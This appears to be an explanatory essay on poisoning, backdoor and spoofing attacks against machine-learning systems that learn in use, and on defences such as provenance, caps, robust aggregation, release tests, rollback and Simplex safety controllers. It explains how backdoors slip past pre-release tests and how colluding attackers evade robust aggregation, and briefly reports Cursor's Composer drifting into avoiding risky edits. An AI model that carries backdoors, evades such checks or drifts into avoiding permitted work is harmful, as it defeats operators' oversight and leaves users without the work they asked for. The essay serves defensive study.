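In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert published a video of a man pulling a small cart through Berlin with 99 second-hand smartphones in it, all running Google Maps. As the cart passed, streets on the map turned from green to red, including the one outside Google's office. Weckert told Android Authority that each phone had its own SIM card and Google account. Maps estimates traffic from the position and speed of people's phones, so it mistook the cart for dozens of drivers moving at walking pace.

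According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), the jam appeared on Google Maps only while the cart was moving along an empty street. If the cart stopped, the jam disappeared, and if a car drove past at normal speed, Maps showed normal traffic again. Maps can't simply be averaging speeds, because with 99 phones moving at 4 km/h, one car at 50 km/h would raise the average only to about 4.5 km/h. It presumably gives extra weight to a fast vehicle, since no car can drive at 50 km/h through a real jam.

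So the cart changed the map's current picture of one street, and a single accurate observation could correct it. This fits Google's statement, reported by Digital Trends, that its traffic data are "refreshed continuously". If Google also stores speeds to predict traffic on later days, the cart might have slightly affected those predictions, but nobody has reported such an effect. The attack's effect was much closer to that of evasion than to that of an attack on learning.

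It could still have had physical consequences. Ahlert (2020), in *Google Maps Hacks*, points out that drivers are sent another way when a street is marked red. Fewer cars are then left to show that the street is clear, so the false jam would last longer, but only while somebody kept pulling the cart.

The evidence for this comes mainly from Weckert himself, and Android Authority initially warned that the video might be a hoax. Google's reply was good-humoured and didn't dispute the result, and a senior engineer on Maps wrote that such a trick was possible. Weckert wanted to make people think about the data they rely on, so the cart was a demonstration on a live service rather than a hostile attack.

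### How complete is the public record?

No attack on what a deployed robot had learned seems to have been publicly confirmed. Researchers have used roadside signs to misdirect drones and votes to teach a language model about an invented animal, but these were demonstrations on systems they had set up for the purpose.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), searched for real attacks on machine learning in general. They collected eight examples from the ATLAS catalogue and from well-known papers that claimed to be realistic. Several were academic exercises, and it was hard to see why a real attacker would attempt them. They searched specifically for poisoning attacks by people with partial or no knowledge of the system, a description that fits nearly all outsiders, and found none. They also mention a 2021 survey of attacks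 on recommender systems that documented no practical case in the wild.

The researchers argue that poisoning is rare because attackers have easier options. In their model, the risk from an attack is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do, and they put the probability of poisoning close to zero. This is fairly persuasive for robots, since somebody who can edit a warehouse robot's logs can probably also steal the stock or unplug the charger. It is less persuasive for products that learn from the public, where a false report may be the easiest option available, as Gmail's spammers evidently thought. The probabilities are also the researchers' own judgements. They excluded attacks that relied only on human effort, such as the one on Tay, so they would presumably also have excluded a crowd of people pressing a thumbs-up button.

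The catalogue accepted only 31 case studies between 2020 and spring 2025, according to Trend Micro, which contributed one of them. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that attacks on machine-learning systems are significantly more common than many practitioners realise. If that is right, most attacks never reach a public list, though the claim covers all attacks on these systems, not just those on learning.

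For robots, the best explanation is probably that hardly any learned in use until recently. The fleets that retrain on their own recordings date mostly from late 2025 and 2026, so attackers have had few targets and little time. Those robots also tend to work in places that outsiders can't easily enter, and their logs are harder to reach than the "not spam" button that trains an email filter.

Some attacks could have gone undetected. A robot that has learned from false recordings may just seem to have had a bad update, so its operator would have little reason to suspect sabotage. Few companies are likely to be looking for such attacks. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to making their models robust.

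Companies also have little to gain from publishing what they find. Microsoft apologised for Tay within two days but never released the logs that would settle what happened, and Google disclosed the attempts on Gmail but not their outcome. Both had reason to comment, since Tay's tweets were public and Google could promote Gmail's defences. A robot maker that quietly deleted some false recordings and retrained its model would have no public incident to explain and no defence to promote.

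## How can an operator limit, notice and undo such an attack?

A robot maker can delete false recordings and retrain its model only if it has noticed them and can still identify them. Both depend on what it did before the attack. Some defences suit only one kind of learner, such as filters for labelled streams, bandit algorithms that tolerate limited corruption, or tasks whose structure blocks low-effort reward attacks. An operator can use the others with almost any system that learns while in use.

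### Knowing where the data came from

For every item that may reach training, the operator can record which device or account sent it, when, who labelled it and which version of the model was running. Vassilev and colleagues recommend tracking where data sets come from and attesting to their integrity, which means showing that nobody has altered them. If a robot cryptographically signs its recordings before sending them, an intruder in the storage system can't edit them unnoticed. Signing doesn't reveal that an attacker staged the recorded scene, because the recording itself is genuine. These records of where data came from also reduce privacy, because the operator has to keep the link between people and their data for as long as a model that learned from the data is in use.

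An operator can also clean the data. One method in the same taxonomy adds an item to the training set and removes it if the model's accuracy falls. This requires a lot of retraining, and it would probably miss the preparation in the attack by Pang and colleagues, which hardly changed accuracy. Cleaning works best against attackers who supply a large share of the data and less well against careful ones.

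### Limiting what one source can do

The voting attack by Hillel and colleagues used 200 votes. With a limit of five votes per account per update, the attacker would have needed 40 accounts to cast them all in one update. But this limit does little if updates are frequent. With a new model every five hours, one account could still cast 200 votes in just over eight days, so the operator should also limit each account's total votes over months.

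Caps on how much data each source can contribute fail when an attacker can easily get more accounts, as Gmail's spammers could. They should work better for robots, since an attacker can't easily add 40 robots to somebody else's warehouse, but an attacker who broke into the server that collects the logs would bypass them. Caps also restrict honest sources that have unusual data. If only one robot works in the cold store, a cap on its data limits what the fleet can learn about ice.

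Some defences guarantee a stricter cap by dividing the training data into separate groups, training a model on each and taking a majority vote. Suppose an operator assigns its robots to 11 groups, and the models vote 8 to 3 to stop. A false recording affects only its own group's model, so an attacker would have to corrupt three groups to reverse the decision. However, the operator has to train and run 11 models, each trained on only a fraction of the data, and corrupting a single group could reverse a vote of 6 to 5.

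### Combining updates from a fleet

When many robots train one model, a server has to combine their updates. Taking a plain average is a poor way to do this because a single faulty machine can skew it by any amount, as *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) points out. Suppose nine robots report that a setting should be raised by 1.0 and a tenth reports 100. The mean is (9 × 1.0 + 100)/10 = 10.9, while the median, or middle value, is 1.0. The median would still be 1.0 if the false report were a million.

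Researchers call a device "Byzantine" if it may send anything, whether through malice or malfunction. Byzantine-robust methods replace the average with a statistic such as the median, computed separately for each of the model's weights. Another popular choice is the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

These methods weaken when honest robots differ and attackers cooperate. For example, seven honest robots on different floors might report 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, with a median of 1.0. If three attackers agree to report 1.6, their reports are within the honest range, but the median of the ten rises to 1.3, and the attackers can push in the same direction again in the next round. If the honest robots had all reported 1.0, the three attackers couldn't have moved the median.

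According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), most guarantees for robust aggregation assume that honest updates cluster tightly. In practice they often don't, because a phone's data depend on its owner's habits and a hospital's scans depend on its local patients. *ProDiGy* (2025) reports that harmful updates become harder to tell from honest ones as these differences grow, and that colluding attackers can use this to bias the shared model in a direction they choose.

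The operator also has to guess how many attackers there are. If two of the ten robots report 100 and the trimmed mean drops only one value from each end, the result is 13.4. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) tests such wrong guesses on 16 simulated devices that jointly learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows the shared model's accuracy.

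| Real attackers | Attackers allowed for | Devices with very different data | Devices with similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| 0 | 1 | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| 0 | 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 3 | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 4 | 7 | 43.7% | 74.0% |

With ten classes, 10% accuracy is no better than guessing. When there were four attackers, a defence that allowed for only three did nearly as badly as no defence, at least when the data differed a lot.

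Chen and colleagues also prove that overestimating has an unavoidable cost. In the worst case, the error that remains after long training is proportional to

G² · f̂/(n − f − f̂),

where n is the number of devices, f the number of real attackers, f̂ the number the operator allows for, and G a measure of how much the honest devices' data differ. With 16 devices and no attackers, allowing for seven instead of one makes the fraction about 12 times as large. The reason is that a rule able to ignore seven attackers can also ignore seven honest devices with unusual data.

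The attackers in this experiment sent random noise and didn't cooperate, so the table probably overstates how well the defence works. Vassilev and colleagues note that motivated attackers can get past robust aggregation by designing their updates to satisfy its rules. Still, allowing for one bad robot in a fleet of similar ones seems to do little harm, since it reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point.

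### Testing a candidate before release

A test before each release should stop a general loss of quality. It delays the release somewhat, and the operator needs test cases that never enter training.

A model with a backdoor can easily pass a test on ordinary inputs. If the trigger appears in one of every 10,000 such inputs, a test on 1,000 of them has about a 90% chance of not containing it. Even if the trigger appears once, the score drops by only 0.1 percentage points, which looks like noise. An attacker can make the chance that such a test reveals the backdoor close to zero by choosing as the trigger an object that nobody else would put on the table.

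Some tools search the model itself for signs of a backdoor. Those that try to reconstruct the trigger generally assume it is a fixed pattern. Another approach requires training thousands of models for comparison, which is impractical for a product that changes every five hours. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a result showing that no method can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without some assumption about the attack.

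An operator can also miss slow damage by comparing each candidate model only with the version before it. If every update lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, each one looks harmless, but a model that updates every five hours loses about a point a day. Also comparing candidates with a version from several months ago would reveal the decline.

### Watching for drift

Real use covers far more situations than any test set, so the operator should keep monitoring the system after release. Cursor's engineers were monitoring Composer after its release when they noticed that it had begun to avoid risky edits.

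An operator can help detect an attack by running a frozen copy of an earlier version on the same inputs as the current one, without letting the copy control anything. Because the inputs are the same, any disagreement comes from what the system has learned since the copy was made, not from a change in conditions such as the weather. Running both versions roughly doubles the computing needed. Somebody also has to judge the disagreements, because useful learning causes them too. The comparison can't expose a backdoor until somebody triggers it.

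### Going back to an earlier version

Once the operator finds damage, the quickest remedy is to restore an earlier version of the system. The backup has to include the learner's whole state, because an agent with restored weights but newer notes may go on misbehaving. Restoring it also discards everything the system has legitimately learned since the backup was made.

Rollback fails if the attack is older than the oldest backup. It also fails if the false data stay in the logs and the next round of training reuses them, as Physical Intelligence's method would.

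An operator can easily remove one bad item from a simple learner, such as one that keeps an average. If a false reading of 20 mm has raised the average width of 100 parts to 10.1 mm, subtracting it gives the average of the other 99: (100 × 10.1 − 20)/99 = 10 mm. There is no such formula for a neural network, because each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced. The dependable method is to return to a version from before the bad data and retrain it without that data, which can take a lot of computing.

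The operator must also know which data to leave out. Vassilev and colleagues describe "poison forensics", which traces an error the model makes in use back to the training examples that caused it. This helps only after someone has noticed the error. Operators can also try to clean a model by fine-tuning it or removing parts of the network, but some backdoors, such as the one by Zhou and colleagues, survive fine-tuning.

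If the learner acts, removing false data may not be enough. The operator may also have to send the delivery robot back to corridor A to collect accurate readings.

Restoring a model also does not undo what the robots did in the warehouse. Pallets may be in the wrong places, a shelf may be bent, and a parcel may be on its way to the wrong customer. The operator should stop the robots and have somebody check the site before the restored model starts work there, because the model may never have encountered such disorder. Some harm cannot be repaired, so machines that move also need protection that works before they act.

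### Checking sensors against each other

If three sensors measure the same thing and an attacker controls one, the other two still agree, and the machine can use the majority reading, as in an example from *Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation* (2025). Sensors that measure different quantities can also check each other. A speedometer can expose a false GPS position, since a drone flying at 1 m/s can't have moved 10 m in a second.

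*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows that a machine with linear dynamics can recover its true state only if fewer than half of its sensors are false. It can therefore tolerate one false sensor out of three or four, and two out of five. If two of a drone's four sensors put it at 2 m and the other two put it at 5 m, the readings don't show which pair is correct.

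*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to a real drone. An ordinary safety filter changes the drone's commands as little as possible to keep it within a permitted area, but it assumes the position it receives is correct. The researchers set the permitted area to a square 6 m wide and falsified one of eight position and speed readings. With the ordinary filter, the drone left the square when they held the reading constant, scaled it or shifted it by 1.5 m. Their own filter calculates where the drone could be if any one reading is false, and permits only commands that are safe from all those positions. It brought the drone back and kept it inside, though on a more cautious path in the shift test.

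The guarantee holds only if at most one reading is false, noise in the others stays within a known limit, and a safe command always exists. If the filter finds no safe command, the drone receives an order to stop. In the real flights, the second set of readings was a copy of the first, so the flights didn't test two separate GPS receivers, both of which a single transmitter might deceive.

Adding sensors doesn't always make a system harder to deceive. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor vulnerabilities, describes systems that combine several sensors but rely so heavily on one that falsifying it misleads the whole system. Some cars check radio messages from other vehicles against their own cameras and radar, but *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out that this check fails if an attacker can falsify both. It recommends either sensors that an attacker would have to deceive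 in different ways, or hardware that can verify that nobody has tampered with the readings.

### A simple controller that takes over

An operator can also protect a machine without detecting the attack. In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller runs the machine while a monitor checks that the machine stays in a safe region. If the machine is about to leave that region, a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over. This general approach is called runtime assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it because work before deployment cannot guarantee that a learning system will encounter only behaviour its designers anticipated.

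The safe region contains the states from which the backup controller can still rescue the machine. A robot that takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.35 m to stop from 1 m/s, but 1.2 m from 2 m/s. If it is moving at 2 m/s towards a wall one metre away, it has already left the safe region, although it hasn't hit anything yet.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built two such systems for *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). One balances a pendulum. Its monitor calculates an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the safe region. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control only when it falls to 0.1, so the two controllers don't keep switching back and forth.

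The other system is a rover with a laser scanner, whose safety software lowers the speed limit as the rover gets closer to an obstacle. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the software ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. When they simulated an attack that doubled the learned controller's speed commands, the software slowed the rover near walls, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor. The safety software ran in an isolated part of the same computer, without internet access. Nesti and colleagues report that this separation made the system considerably harder to design and left fewer computing resources for each part.

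The guarantee doesn't depend on the learned controller, which is a great advantage for a system that learns in use. It holds no matter how badly an attacker has corrupted the controller's weights, as long as the monitor and the backup don't learn from the same data.

A backup controller still needs trustworthy sensors. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves that its design prevents collisions when a self-driving car's learned system misses an obstacle. The proof assumes that every sensor works correctly, that the brakes work, that obstacles don't move towards the car and that the car starts in a safe state. The car must also drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which its laser scanner is certain to detect the obstacle. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply if an attacker falsifies the scanner's readings. It also covers only collisions, so it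 wouldn't prevent a corrupted robot from taking parcels to the wrong address.

A safety layer can also be too cautious. In simulations by Bansal and colleagues, a car without the safety layer hit an obstacle in its lane in all ten runs, and cars with it never did. But when the obstacle was parked in the next lane, an older version of the safety layer braked needlessly, and the car finished only one run in ten. With the new version it finished seven, because that version uses the learned system's lane detection to determine which obstacles matter. This design relies on lane detection still working when obstacle detection fails. That may be a reasonable assumption for accidents, but an attacker could try to make both fail, particularly since one neural network did both jobs in the test.

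*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) describes another approach to giving the learned controller more freedom. The system calculates the safe region for the current situation and chooses between several backup controllers. If engineers can certify only a small safe region, a backup will often take over when there is no danger, and an attacker could deliberately cause this.

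### How fast should a system learn?

Many of these measures slow learning down, which is hard to avoid. For example, cutting the conveyor-belt machine's fixed step from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the damage from a false reading to a tenth, but the machine then needs about 230 readings instead of 22 to cover 90% of the distance after a real change.

But slower learning doesn't stop a patient attacker. If the attacker consistently makes one reading in ten 10 mm too high, the estimate settles about 1 mm too high with either step. The operator needs a cap or a median to counter this.

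The surest way to prevent an attacker from steering a model's weights is to freeze them. Users then get the same model that evaluators tested, false feedback can't change it, and developers have weeks to inspect the data for the next version. For a machine that could injure somebody, this is a strong argument. (It doesn't cover an agent that keeps writing notes.)

A frozen model can still fail. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that neural networks can do much worse when conditions differ from those in training. Freezing also doesn't prevent evasion. Because the model doesn't change, attackers can practise on it, and a sign that fools it today will still fool it next month.

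The error rates that Su and colleagues measured on distorted photographs allow a rough comparison of adaptive and frozen models. If the damage ended with each attack, the adaptive method TENT would make fewer errors overall than a frozen model as long as it was under the strongest attack less than about 44% of the time. But an average is a poor guide when one error can cause a crash. More robust methods such as CoTTA did better than the frozen model even under attack.

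How fast a system should learn therefore depends largely on how much harm a mistake can do. A bad code suggestion usually wastes a few seconds, and engineers test each version, so Cursor's five-hour cycle seems defensible. Jackson and colleagues say that their training signal is noisy and needs large batches to make progress, so there is time to check the data before each update. AgiBot's robots can receive new weights within seconds, which leaves no time for such a check. For a robot arm that works beside people, a weekly update that somebody has inspected seems better, since few factories change enough in a week to need faster updates.
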